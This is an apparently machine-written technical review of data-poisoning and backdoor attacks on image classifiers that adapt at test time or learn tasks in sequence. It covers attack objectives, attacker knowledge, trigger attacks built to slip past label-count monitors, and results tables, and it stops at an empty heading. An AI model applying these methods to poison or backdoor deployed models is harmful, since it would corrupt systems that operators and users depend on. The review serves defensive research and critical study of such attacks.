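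Ten images are enough because of how the update rule weights them. On a freshly deployed model, the first image supplies about 10% of the new statistics. After ten images, the training data accounts for 45% of them and the noise for 55%. The blending weight then shrinks towards 0.005, so later images count for less. Benign images also dilute the poison, and another 500 of them leave at most 8% of the earlier statistics. Cong and colleagues saw this recovery on heavily blurred images. Accuracy was 66.17% after 500 poisoned inputs followed by 500 benign ones, but 44.43% in the reverse order, compared with 58.10% for the unadapted model. They found similar recovery with all four methods, so an attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep sending poisoned inputs.

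TTT was also easy to damage. A hundred poisoned images lowered its accuracy on blurred pictures by 36.9 points. Cong and colleagues point out that TTT updates its whole feature extractor, while the other methods update only the BN layers. Tent lost far less accuracy per poisoned image. After 40 batches, or 8,000 poisoned images, its accuracy fell by 12.5 points on foggy pictures and 15.2 on low-contrast ones. RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1 points. In these tests the evaluation images were in separate, benign batches, so the losses come from changed weights rather than distorted batch statistics. They are consistent with the tiny steps in the two-class example.

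All of those figures describe a model that receives only poison for a while. The paper reports a drop of 6.13 points when poison made up 10% of a mixed stream, less than a fifth of the drop from ten consecutive images. The comparison is loose, because the mixed-stream experiments use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the same experiments, TTT's accuracy on clean images was 93.43% with no poison, 88.50% when half the stream was poisoned and 86.60% when four-fifths was. Tent lost 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 on low-contrast ones when a fifth of the stream was poisoned.

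### Poison in a live stream

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier papers may have exaggerated the danger by assuming too much. In the realistic test they propose, the attacker may know the model's design and initial weights, for instance because the operator started from a public model, but cannot see the current weights or other users' inputs. The attacker must send poisoned inputs while the model is already serving users, since an attacker can rarely reach the model before the first real user does. Every input the attacker sends counts towards the attack's budget, because a long run of queries from one account may trigger an alert.

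The Distribution Invading Attack breaks these rules because it needs the model's weights and access to other people's inputs. Su and colleagues class TePA, Cong and colleagues' attack, as one that takes place before adaptation begins, although Cong and colleagues' mixed-stream tests come close to an attack during adaptation. TePA's attacker has neither the initial weights nor any outputs, whereas Su and colleagues' attacker starts from the initial weights and reads the model's full output probabilities on the submitted inputs.

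Those probabilities keep the surrogate current. The usual black-box attacks send many near-copies of one input to a fixed model and estimate gradients from the replies, but an adapting model changes with every query. Su and colleagues instead start the surrogate $\hat{\theta}$ at the released weights. After each poisoned batch $\mathcal{B}_a$, they train it to give the same probabilities $h$ as the target $\theta_t$ gave:

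$$\mathcal{L}_{dist} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_a|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_a} \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat{\theta}_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat{\theta}_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The attacker searches for poisoned inputs entirely on the surrogate, so the target receives each one only once. If a service returned only the top label, this attacker would have much less to copy.

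The attacker also needs a substitute for the victims' inputs. They can use their own clean images and search for poison that makes the model misclassify them. Su and colleagues found that this tends to produce poison that distorts the BN statistics of one particular batch, and the effect disappears when the benign inputs arrive in a different batch. The poisoned images' internal features also ended up far from those of ordinary images, so what the model learned from the poisoned images did not carry over to ordinary ones.

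Their remedy is to aim the attack at the poisoned images themselves while keeping their features ordinary. For each layer $l$ before a normalization, they fit a bell curve to the features of the clean image and another to those of its poisoned version. They then minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_a|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_a}\mathcal{L}_{atk}(x;\hat{\theta}_t) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{\mu}^l,\tilde{\Sigma}^l)\big)$$

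where $\mathcal{L}_{atk}$ is the attack loss, $L$ is the number of layers, and each weight $\lambda_l$ grows for as long as the features in that layer differ. A model that adapts to such images learns wrong answers for inputs whose early features look normal, and it then applies them to other people's normal inputs.

There are two choices of attack loss. The high-entropy version, called the Notch High Entropy attack, sets the true class's target probability to zero and divides the probability evenly among the wrong classes, so with ten classes each wrong class gets one-ninth. Su and colleagues reason that uncertain inputs cause large updates. At exactly this target, however, the entropy has no gradient with respect to any logit, as with the evenly split prediction in the two-class example. Real poisoned inputs presumably miss the target a little, and adaptation then raises the probability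 of whichever wrong class is slightly ahead.

Some adaptation methods skip uncertain inputs, so the low-entropy version makes the surrogate misclassify images with high confidence. If the attack pushed every image towards the same wrong class, the model would collapse, or methods that give less weight to over-represented classes would discount the poison. The Balanced Low Entropy attack therefore pairs each true class with a different wrong one, chosen from the mistakes the model is already most likely to make.

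In ablations on CIFAR-10-C, the low-entropy attack against Tent raised the error on benign inputs from 19.7% to 54.1% with the feature penalty, but only to 20.2% without it. The error was 38.1% when the surrogate kept the released weights instead of being updated, and 56.8% when the attacker used the true current weights, so updating the surrogate gave nearly all the benefit of full access. The high-entropy attack raised the error to 73.9% with the surrogate and 73.6% with the true weights. The gap was somewhat larger against EATA, where the low-entropy attack reached 45.2% with the surrogate and 52.3% with the true weights.

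### Is adaptation more robust than earlier papers suggested?

In the main experiments, poisoned batches alternate with benign ones and make up half the stream, and corruption is at its heaviest level. Su and colleagues use "attack success rate" to mean the error rate on benign inputs. Each cell below gives that error rate without an attack, then under the stronger of their two attacks, marked H for high entropy or L for low entropy.

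| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7 → 73.9% (H) | 60.3 → 92.1% (H) | 63.5 → 78.0% (H) |
| RPL | 21.0 → 72.4% (H) | 47.1 → 91.7% (H) | not tested |
| EATA | 18.0 → 45.2% (L) | 32.2 → 47.3% (L) | not tested |
| TTAC | 17.4 → 34.0% (L) | 31.9 → 34.6% (L) | not tested |
| SAR | 18.9 → 26.8% (L) | 31.6 → 56.1% (H) | 61.3 → 72.6% (H) |
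| CoTTA | 16.5 → 18.1% (L) | 32.1 → 32.8% (L) | 63.0 → 66.4% (L) |
| ROID | 16.4 → 19.1% (L) | 29.1 → 32.3% (L) | 53.4 → 57.7% (H) |

TTAC aligns the features of test inputs with those of the training data. SAR filters its inputs and uses an optimizer that favours regions where the loss is flat. ROID weights inputs by certainty and diversity, and repeatedly mixes the model's original parameters back in.

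Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are more robust than earlier papers suggested. The table supports this conclusion well for CoTTA and ROID. An attacker who supplied half the stream and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, more than twice Cong and colleagues' limit, raised their error by at most about four points. The older attacks, adapted to the new rules, also had little effect on average. On CIFAR-10-C, the Distribution Invading Attack raised the mean error of the seven methods from 18.3% to 20.1%, and TePA raised it to 21.7%.

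The conclusion does not extend to Tent and RPL, which earlier papers had attacked most. On both CIFAR benchmarks, these two did far worse than a frozen model. The attacks only partly explain Tent's result on CIFAR-100-C, because it runs through one corruption after another without a reset and reaches 60.3% error even without an attack. One older poisoning method, which steers images towards the next class on the list, lowered this error to 33.9%.

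The weak results of the Distribution Invading Attack are also little evidence about a service that mixes several users' inputs in one batch. The attack works through the shared mean and variance. In Su and colleagues' version, the attacker has to use the initial weights and stand-ins for the victims' images, and the benign inputs arrive in separate batches. Their protocol therefore mainly measures damage through the weights, which is slower than damage through the mean and variance. An attacker whose images share a batch with the victim's can still use the faster route.

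Half the stream is also a large share for an attacker who, by the paper's own standard, should not monopolize the service. Tests with smaller shares on CIFAR-10-C are the closest match to a realistic attacker. With 10% poison, the high-entropy attack raised Tent's error from 20.7% to 39.2%, while the low-entropy attack raised EATA's from 18.0% to 22.2% and SAR's from 19.0% to 19.9%. With 20% poison, the three methods' error rates reached 62.2%, 28.3% and 21.3%. Su and colleagues describe both attacks as effective at every budget, which overstates the result for SAR, whose error rose by only about one point with 10% poison.

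Timing had a smaller effect. When the attacker concentrated the same number of poisoned batches in a short period, EATA's error under the low-entropy attack on CIFAR-10-C rose to 51.0%, but the average across all seven methods barely changed. The two new attacks were not always the strongest. On ImageNet-C, an ordinary adversarial attack that maximizes the classification loss did more damage than either of them to CoTTA (68.8%) and ROID (59.9%). An attack designed for methods that average their weights might do even more, so the small numbers for CoTTA and ROID are not an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do.

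### Poisoning a model shared between devices

In a federated system, the attacker doesn't need to share a server's input stream with the victims. Federated learning lets many devices, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. A server sends out the model, each client updates it on local data, and the server averages the updates. In federated test-time adaptation, the local data are the unlabelled inputs that each client is classifying. Poisoned inputs at one client change that client's weights, and averaging passes part of the change to the other clients.

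Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, adapt Su and colleagues' attack to this setting. The malicious client sees only its own data and the global model that the server broadcasts. It may not take part in every round, and it keeps the size of its update within normal bounds. Because it cannot see the other clients' updates, it predicts them from history. If $\theta^t$ is the current global model, $\Delta\theta_a$ the attacker's own update and $\eta$ the server's step size, the attacker expects the next model to be

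$$\hat{\theta}^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\,\big(\widehat{\Delta\theta}_{-a} + \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

where $\widehat{\Delta\theta}_{-a}$ is the average change over recent rounds minus the attacker's estimated contribution. When the real model arrives, the attacker compares the two and corrects the estimate. It then prepares images with Su and colleagues' high- or low-entropy objectives, plus a simpler penalty that keeps the mean and variance of the features close to normal.

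The threat model describes a single malicious client, but the main experiments use five out of ten and poison half of each malicious batch, so a quarter of all the data is poisoned. With Tent and plain averaging, the accuracy of the honest clients fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.13% to 55.15% on CIFAR-100-C. The frozen model scored 54.28% on CIFAR-100-C, so the attack removed almost all the benefit of adapting there. Three other ways of combining the updates gave nearly identical results.

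Here CoTTA lost more than Tent, the reverse of Su and colleagues' finding. With CoTTA, the honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.61% to 74.82% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.94% to 50.67% on CIFAR-100-C. Iftee and colleagues attribute CoTTA's larger loss to the fact that it updates, and therefore shares, more parameters. But some of the loss must have another cause. Honest clients running CoTTA still scored 3.3 and 4.5 points lower in the attack condition when clients shared no updates, even though nothing then connected them to the attackers. For Tent, the corresponding differences were 0.1 and 1.4 points, so its figures are easier to trust.

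Knowing the exact weights again made little difference. Iftee and colleagues also ran a white-box version of their strongest attack. Under it, honest clients scored 77.41% on CIFAR-10-C and 54.58% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 77.95% and 55.15% under the version that had to guess the weights.

Accuracy under attack also fell as the clients' batches shrank, from 78.17% with 200 inputs per batch to 71.05% with 10. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight of each poisoned input in a small batch. But the malicious clients poisoned half of every batch whatever its size, and small batches give noisier BN statistics even without an attacker, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of each input's weight from the effect of noisier statistics.

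### Failures that only the trigger sets off

An operator without labels cannot measure accuracy but can count how often the model predicts each class. If 200 benign inputs are spread evenly over ten classes, each label should appear about 20 times, with chance variation of about 4. An attack that makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign would leave one label with no predictions and another with about 40, which a simple monitor would detect.

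Nguyen and Nguyen built their trigger attack to avoid this giveaway. If 10 of the 200 inputs carry the trigger, one from each of the ten classes, the target label rises from about 20 predictions to about 29 and each of the other labels loses one. One such batch would raise little suspicion, but over ten batches the target label would appear about 290 times instead of 200, while chance variation is only about 13. The attack therefore stays hidden in the counts only if triggered inputs are rare.

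Nguyen and Nguyen compared their attack with two others that target whole classes, one by Su and colleagues and one from Rifat and colleagues' *On the adversarial vulnerability of label-free test-time adaptation* (2025), which they call FCA. According to Nguyen and Nguyen, the FCA attacker knows the initial model but not the current weights or other users' inputs, and can either raise errors generally or make the model assign a chosen label to a whole class.

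In their original forms, neither attack could exploit a trigger, and both stayed below 9% success on CIFAR-10-C. Nguyen and Nguyen then applied their own training procedure to both attacks. With the wave trigger, FCA's success rate rose to 52–63% across five adaptation methods, and that of Su and colleagues' attack rose to 23–38%. FCA also shifted the distribution of predicted labels at least five times as far from normal as the trigger attack did (KL divergence above 0.03, against 0.006). On ImageNet-C, FCA's success rate was close to the trigger attack's, at 87–96% against 95–97%.

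The training procedure is a form of meta-learning, which here means varying the simulated batches at random so that the poison still works on a batch the attacker has never seen. In each round, 5% to 20% of the images carry the trigger, 40% to 60% carry the adjustable changes, and the rest stay clean. These shares change from round to round, and every attacker image is used as poison at some point in the 500 rounds. The stealth loss compares the predictions on the clean images with the predictions on the same images in an unaltered batch.

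A two-dimensional example shows why simply adding the attack loss and the stealth loss ruined the attack. Suppose the attack gradient is $a = (1, 0)$ and the stealth gradient is $c = (-0.9, 0.4)$. Their sum, $(0.1, 0.4)$, mostly serves stealth and improves the attack only a tenth as fast as $a$ alone. Nguyen and Nguyen instead choose a direction $d$ that improves both losses as far as possible while staying close to $a$:

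$$\max_{d}\;\min_{w\in[0,1]}\;\big(wa+(1-w)c\big)^{\top} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d-a\|_M \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|$$

The distance limit guarantees that $d$ keeps at least half of the attack gradient's strength in its original direction, so each small step makes the attack stronger. The subscript $M$ marks a distance that gives more weight to movement towards the stealth gradient when the two gradients disagree more. With the CIFAR-10-C settings and directly opposed gradients, $d$ can move towards the stealth gradient by only about 11% of the length of $a$, instead of the 50% allowed without this weighting. The guarantee applies before the attacker clips the changes to the allowed pixel range, and about 3% of steps failed to improve the attack after clipping.

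This restored the attack's success, but stealth improved less than the label counts suggest. Nguyen and Nguyen also measured how far the attack shifted the entropy of untargeted predictions, and how often a prediction changed when they slightly altered the image. On both measures, their attack scored about the same as a version trained without the stealth loss (0.225 against 0.245 for entropy, and 20.19 against 20.12 for consistency). An operator who monitored either signal would therefore have about the same chance of catching both versions. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that other monitors, such as detectors that track changes over time, remain untested.

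Success also depends on the network. The rates near 90% come from a ResNet-32. On a ResNet-50 adapting to the same CIFAR-10-C images, the wave trigger worked 41–76% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. An almost invisible trigger that slightly warps the image worked 81–100% of the time, so the attack does not need a conspicuous mark. The poisoning was also fairly hard to see, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. The attacker's share of each batch remains the most demanding requirement.

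### The assumptions side by side

The results below are in different measures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. For FCA, the attacker's level of control and the result come from Nguyen and Nguyen's adapted version.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading Attack (Wu and colleagues) | Current weights and every input in the batch | 5% of one batch | Give one chosen image a chosen wrong label | 93–99.5% success on ImageNet-C, 23–26% on CIFAR-10-C |
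| TePA (Cong and colleagues) | Adaptation method and similar training data; no weights or outputs | Ten images in a row, or 10% of a mixed stream | Lower overall accuracy | 76.2% to 41.8% with DUA after ten images; 6.1 points lost in the mixed stream |
| Live-stream poisoning (Su and colleagues) | Initial weights and output probabilities on own inputs | 10% or 50% of the stream | Raise the error on other users' inputs | CIFAR-10-C error with Tent rose to 39.2% at 10% and 73.9% at 50%; with CoTTA, 18.1% at 50% |
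| FCA (Rifat and colleagues) | Initial weights | Half of each batch | Errors across a class or all inputs; here, triggered inputs only | 52–63% success on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger |
| FedPoisonTTP (Iftee and colleagues) | Broadcast global model and own data | Half the clients, with half of their inputs poisoned | Lower honest clients' accuracy | 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C with Tent |
| Trigger attack (Nguyen and Nguyen) | Initial weights | Half of each batch, or a varying share mostly near 10% | Send only triggered inputs to a chosen label | 90–96% success on CIFAR-10-C at half; about 38% at the smaller share |

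## How can an attacker make a continual learner forget a chosen task?

Developers who train a model on one task after another often cannot keep the old data, because of storage costs or privacy rules. Penalty methods such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) are designed for this situation. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the lack of old data also hides damage. After training on the latest task, the developer can measure accuracy on that task but has no data left for testing the earlier ones, so these measurements will not reveal an attack that ruins one old task and spares the new one.

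The attacker usually poisons the training data of a later task and never touches the data of the task they want the learner to forget. A continual learner normally makes many passes over labelled data, so poisoning 1% of it can have a large effect.

Researchers use "forgetting" for two outcomes. In some attacks the model loses an old skill altogether, and in others it keeps the skill but fails on inputs that contain a trigger.

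### A trigger that works on old tasks

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) attacks EWC with a backdoor. It uses two five-task versions of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. In split MNIST, each task is to tell two digits apart.

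The attacker wants the model to fail on Task 1 but can only change the training data of later tasks. They add a small grey square to the corner of 1% of a later task's images and give those images a wrong label, which is always 0 on permuted MNIST. The model learns to associate the square with 0, and the association carries over to Task 1 images, even though none of them had the square during training.

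Umer and colleagues tested Task 1 on image sets in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the images carried the square. On permuted MNIST, EWC scored 97.8% on Task 1 without an attack. After the attacker poisoned all four later tasks, EWC scored 98.0% on unmarked images and 68.6% when half the images were marked, which implies about 39% on the marked ones. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, EWC scored 91.4% on the half-marked set, which implies about 85% on the marked images. So the paper's claim that an attacker gains complete control by poisoning a single task does not hold for permuted MNIST. On split MNIST, the model classified about 54% of marked images correctly however many tasks the attacker poisoned, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two digits. Accuracy on the other tasks never fell by more than 1.6 points.

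Umer and Polikar later replaced the square with a nearly invisible frame, made by raising black pixels around the digit from 0 to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. They again poisoned 1% of every task after the first. In their main test, which used rotated digits, they put the frame on every Task 1 test image except the zeros. Accuracy on Task 1 fell from 87–88% to 10–11% with EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), three penalty methods that differ in how they calculate a weight's importance. About 10% is the lowest possible score because the unmarked zeros remain correct. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by about one point at most.

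They also attacked two versions of deep generative replay (DGR), which replays generated imitations of old images. Imitations of Task 1 with correct labels would counteract a wrong association, so the attacker puts the frame on real Task 1 images and adds them to the later tasks. This requires some of the old data, but it worked as well as the attack on the penalty methods. Task 1 accuracy fell from 96–97% to 10–12% on rotated digits, and from 96–99% to about 45% on split MNIST, where the attacker again left the zeros unmarked.

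Neither study shows forgetting in the ordinary sense. In the 2020 experiments, the attacked model still classified 96–99% of unmarked Task 1 images correctly, so a developer who had kept a clean Task 1 test set would have found nothing wrong.

### How a penalty can work against the learner

Umer and colleagues argue that EWC itself protects the planted error. EWC's calculation of importance does not distinguish correct associations from planted ones. If a task's data contain marked images, EWC therefore treats the weights that connect the square to the label 0 as important and penalizes changes to them in later training.

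The argument is plausible, but these experiments do not test it. In every schedule, once the attacker starts poisoning tasks, they poison every later task too, so clean training never follows the planted error.

A penalty also leaves room for an attacker who wants the model to lose the old skill outright. When EWC has finished learning task B, its loss is at a minimum, and setting the gradient to zero gives the distance that each weight has moved since task A:

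$$\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i} = -\frac{1}{\lambda F_i}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_B}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, and task A determines $F_i$. The penalty's last factor depends on the data for task B, which the attacker can alter. The penalty increases the loss when weights move, but the new data still determine which weights move and in which direction.

The direction in which the weights move matters because EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately. Suppose two weights have overlapping effects on the old task, so that its loss rises by $\frac{1}{2}(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.8\,d_1 d_2)$ when they move by $d_1$ and $d_2$. EWC ignores the last term, which involves both weights. If both weights move by $d$, the loss rises by $1.9d^2$. If one moves by $d$ and the other by $-d$, it rises by only $0.1d^2$. The penalty is the same in both cases, although the damage differs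 by a factor of 19. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training data to push the weights in the harmful direction, but an attacker can search for data that do.

### Noise aimed at one old task

Han and colleagues carried out such a search. Their attacker leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the images of the newest task. The noise comes from a small neural network, which takes an image and outputs a change of at most 0.2 per pixel. The attacker trains this network in two repeating steps. They first train a temporary copy of the victim model on the noisy images, with the same penalty as the victim, and save its weights along the way. They then return to each saved point, simulate one more update, and adjust the noise to increase

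$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\theta(x^t), y^t\big) - \sum_{i \neq t,\,N} \mathcal{L}_{kd}\big(f_\theta(x^i), f_{\theta^{N-1}}(x^i)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the target task, $N$ is the newest task, and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The second term measures how far the model's outputs on the remaining tasks drift from those of $f_{\theta^{N-1}}$, the model before it learned the newest task. Subtracting this term limits the damage to other tasks. With EWC, this subtraction reduced the average accuracy lost on the untargeted old tasks from 7.2 to 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 points without an attack.

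On permuted MNIST, the attacker altered the images of the fifth and last task. The target task lost between 30 and 40 points:

| Learner and target | No attack | Random noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Task 1 | 90.3% | 86.6% | 60.1% |
| EWC, Task 2 | 94.9% | 93.6% | 56.3% |
| SI, Task 1 | 91.0% | 91.5% | 51.9% |
| SI, Task 2 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 56.2% |

Under attack, both penalty methods did much worse on Task 1 than a network trained on clean data without any protection against forgetting, which kept 80.6% accuracy. Accuracy on the newest task fell by less than two points, so the developer would see nothing unusual. In three of the four cases, the other old tasks lost at most about two points. In the fourth, where the attacker targeted Task 2 of the SI learner, they lost about five points each.

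The attack could do little further damage on split MNIST because EWC's accuracy on Task 1 was already only 43.2%. Accuracy fell to 38.3% under the attack and to 41.3% under random noise. Umer and Polikar had left penalty methods out of their split MNIST tests because these methods already did poorly there without an attack.

This attacker knows the model's weights and holds the training data of every task. The attack is hard to detect because the developer has discarded data that the attacker still has. A data supplier who worked with the developer from the start might have this much access, but few others would, and later attacks need less access.

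### Imitating mislabelled images

The simplest way to erase an old task is to add its images to a later task with wrong labels. Liu and Ditzler (2023) found in *PACOL* that this label-flipping attack greatly damages continual learners. In ordinary training, a few mislabelled images compete with many correctly labelled ones of the same kind. But a penalty method never trains on the old task again, so the mislabelled images may be its only new evidence about that task.

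Label flipping requires control over the labels, and the planted images look out of place. PACOL tries to get the same effect from correctly labelled images of the new task. Suppose the learner, with weights $\theta$ and learning rate $\eta$, takes one gradient step on new data $(X_B, Y_B)$ that include old images $X_A$ with flipped labels $Y_A^{flip}$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_B, Y_B) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_A, Y_A^{flip})$$

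The last term does the damage. If slightly altered new images $X_B^{adv}$ produce the same gradient under their true labels, they will change the weights in the same way. The attacker therefore solves

$$\min_{X_B^{adv}} \; D\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_B^{adv}, Y_B),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_A, Y_A^{flip})\Big)$$

while keeping every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. $D$ is the squared distance between the two gradients for the digit datasets. For the photographs, it is the negative cosine similarity, which compares only their directions.

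The attacker starts with clean new images and computes the flipped-label gradient. The attacker then changes the pixels in 40 small steps that bring the images' own gradient closer to it, and clips the result to the allowed range. (The published algorithm has a plus sign in the pixel update, which would move the gradients apart.) Next, the attacker trains the model on the altered images and repeats the procedure at the new weights, for 10 to 15 rounds in all, so that the images keep working as the victim's weights change during training. The derivation ignores penalties and replay, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim protects its old tasks.

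In the white-box version, the attacker has the target task's data and knows the model's weights before it trains on the poisoned task. The grey-box attacker knows only the network's design, and the black-box attacker does not know even that. These two attackers train a surrogate model on extra data from the target task.

Liu and Ditzler targeted the first of five tasks by poisoning Tasks 4 and 5. The table gives accuracy on Task 1 when 5% of the training data in those two tasks was malicious. The house numbers come from street photographs.

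| Learner and dataset | No attack | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC, rotated digits | 64.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 32.4% |
| SI, rotated digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| DGR, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| DGR, split digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| DGR, split house numbers | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

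White-box PACOL lowered accuracy on the target task by 7 to 21 points, while label flipping lowered it by at least 30. The black-box version did about as well as the white-box one on split digits and house numbers but was weaker on rotated digits. With 1% poison, the white-box attack lowered EWC's accuracy by 3.5 points, about the size of the error bar. On split CIFAR-10, 1% poison lowered DGR's Task 1 accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.9%, whether the attacker used PACOL or flipped labels. Accuracy on the other tasks mostly rose or fell by a few points.

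A 1% label-flipping attack cut DGR's accuracy on rotated digits from 93.3% to 49.6%, while EWC lost only 2.4 points. DGR's drop is surprising, because DGR keeps training on correctly labelled imitations of the old task. If replay covers the four old tasks evenly, the imitations of Task 1 carry about 100 times the weight of the mislabelled images during the fifth task. The imitations may differ visibly from real images, however. The mislabelled images would then be the only real Task 1 images in the later data, which could give them more influence on how DGR classifies the test images, which are also real. Liu and Ditzler did not test this explanation. The comparison with EWC is also loose, because the two learners used different networks and started from very different accuracies.

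PACOL's poisoned images are harder to filter out than images with flipped labels. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of a small digit dataset, then used a filter to discard the 5% of images furthest from the centre of their class. The filter removed 98.5% of the images with flipped labels but only 7.8% of PACOL's, barely more than the 5% that random deletion would remove. On photographs, however, a different detector, a one-class support vector machine run on the network's internal features, removed 57.7% of PACOL's images. A developer could therefore catch many of them, but would have to choose the right detector in advance.

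### Recovering the old data from the model

PACOL's attacker needs examples of the old task, but the attacker in *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) does not. That attacker has the model's current weights and the next task's data, and reconstructs substitutes for the old data from the model.

This technique, model inversion, works because a trained classifier contains some information about what it learned from. The attacker picks a label $\hat{y}$ from old task $t$, starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to minimize

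$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(x^i, \hat{y}^i;\, \theta^*, \psi_t^*) + \sum_i \mathcal{R}_{prior}(x^i) + \alpha_f\,\mathcal{R}_{feat}$$

The first term makes the model assign the chosen label. Here $\theta^*$ is the shared part of the network and $\psi_t^*$ is the head for task $t$, a small output layer that this kind of learner keeps for each task. $\mathcal{R}_{prior}$ penalizes jagged or extreme pixel patterns, which real images rarely have. $\mathcal{R}_{feat}$ compares the mean and variance of the images' activations with the values stored in the batch normalization layers, which summarize the old training data. $\alpha_f$ is the weight on that comparison.

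The attacker then looks for noise $\delta^i$, at most $\epsilon$ per pixel, to add to each image of the newest task $T$. With $M$ stand-ins per old task and $N_T$ new images, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}\big(\hat{x}_t^j, \hat{y}_t^j;\, \tilde\theta(\delta), \psi_t^*\big) \;-\; \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N_T} \mathcal{L}\big(x_T^i, y_T^i;\, \tilde\theta(\delta), \tilde\psi_T(\delta)\big)$$

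where the new weights are the ones that the victim would reach by training on the noisy images:

$$\tilde\theta(\delta), \tilde\psi_T(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta,\,\psi_T} \sum_{i=1}^{N_T} \mathcal{L}\big(x_T^i+\delta^i, y_T^i;\, \theta, \psi_T\big)$$

The first sum rewards errors on the stand-ins for old data. The second rewards good performance on clean images of the new task, in case the developer checks that performance. Here $\eta$ is a weight, not the learning rate. Abbasi and colleagues call the attacker "reckless" when $\eta = 0$ and "cautious" when it is positive.

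Solving for the noise exactly would require differentiating through the victim's whole training run, so the attacker simulates a single gradient step instead. They start from the current weights with a new random head for task $T$, take one step on the noisy images, measure the objective, and trace its gradient back to the noise. Repeating this many times produces the final noise. The simulated step includes no continual learning penalty, so the attacker doesn't need to know which method the victim uses.

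The experiments cover five penalty methods on a ResNet-18, including EWC and ANCL, which trains an auxiliary network to help balance old skills against new ones. CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet are each split into 10 tasks and tinyImageNet into 20, with ten classes per task. The attacker adds noise to all the training images of the last task. The measure is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on old tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. The table shows it in percentage points for $\epsilon = 0.3$, with accuracy on the newest task in brackets.

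| Learner and dataset | No attack | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | −5.2 (68.3%) | −12.2 (57.5%) | −24.7 (42.2%) | −29.1 (25.5%) |
| EWC, miniImageNet | −3.9 (56.8%) | −14.6 (58.0%) | −27.9 (32.2%) | −34.4 (22.5%) |
| EWC, tinyImageNet | −0.4 (53.0%) | −7.3 (44.6%) | −28.4 (11.6%) | −25.9 (16.2%) |
| ANCL, CIFAR-100 | −0.1 (81.5%) | −3.6 (68.5%) | −6.2 (53.8%) | −30.4 (44.3%) |

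The forgetting is severe, but the attack noise is also large. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, a pixel can change by almost a third of its range, and random noise of that size accounts for 7 of the 24 extra points that EWC lost on CIFAR-100. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, random noise had no effect, while the reckless attack increased the loss from 5.2 to 12.6 points.

The cautious attack often does noticeable damage to the new task. In the table, it lowers accuracy on that task by 25 to 41 points, which a developer who knew the clean figure would notice. But the developer never sees that figure and might conclude that the task was hard. In some combinations, the attack stayed hidden. With another penalty method, MAS, on CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the new task lost only 1.2 points while the loss on old tasks grew from 1.8 to 5.8. In 25 of the 30 comparisons, the cautious attack left the new task with higher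 accuracy than the reckless one.

The stand-ins worked as well as real data. EWC forgot 28.8 points on CIFAR-100 when the attacker used them and 28.2 when the attacker had the original images. Leaving out the two extra terms in the inversion reduced forgetting with the stand-ins to 23.6 points. Abbasi and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ was a poor defence because it weakened the attack only slightly and made the victim much worse at learning. The formula for weight movement would suggest this, since a larger $\lambda$ also shrinks useful changes.

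BrainWash damages all old tasks together. To target one task, an attacker could keep only that task's term in the first sum, but Abbasi and colleagues report averages over all old tasks, which do not show whether this would work. The attacker also needs the model's exact weights just before it learns the new task. Getting them is realistic if the developer starts from a published model, but harder if the model has since learned several private tasks.

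### Turning replay into a source of wrong labels

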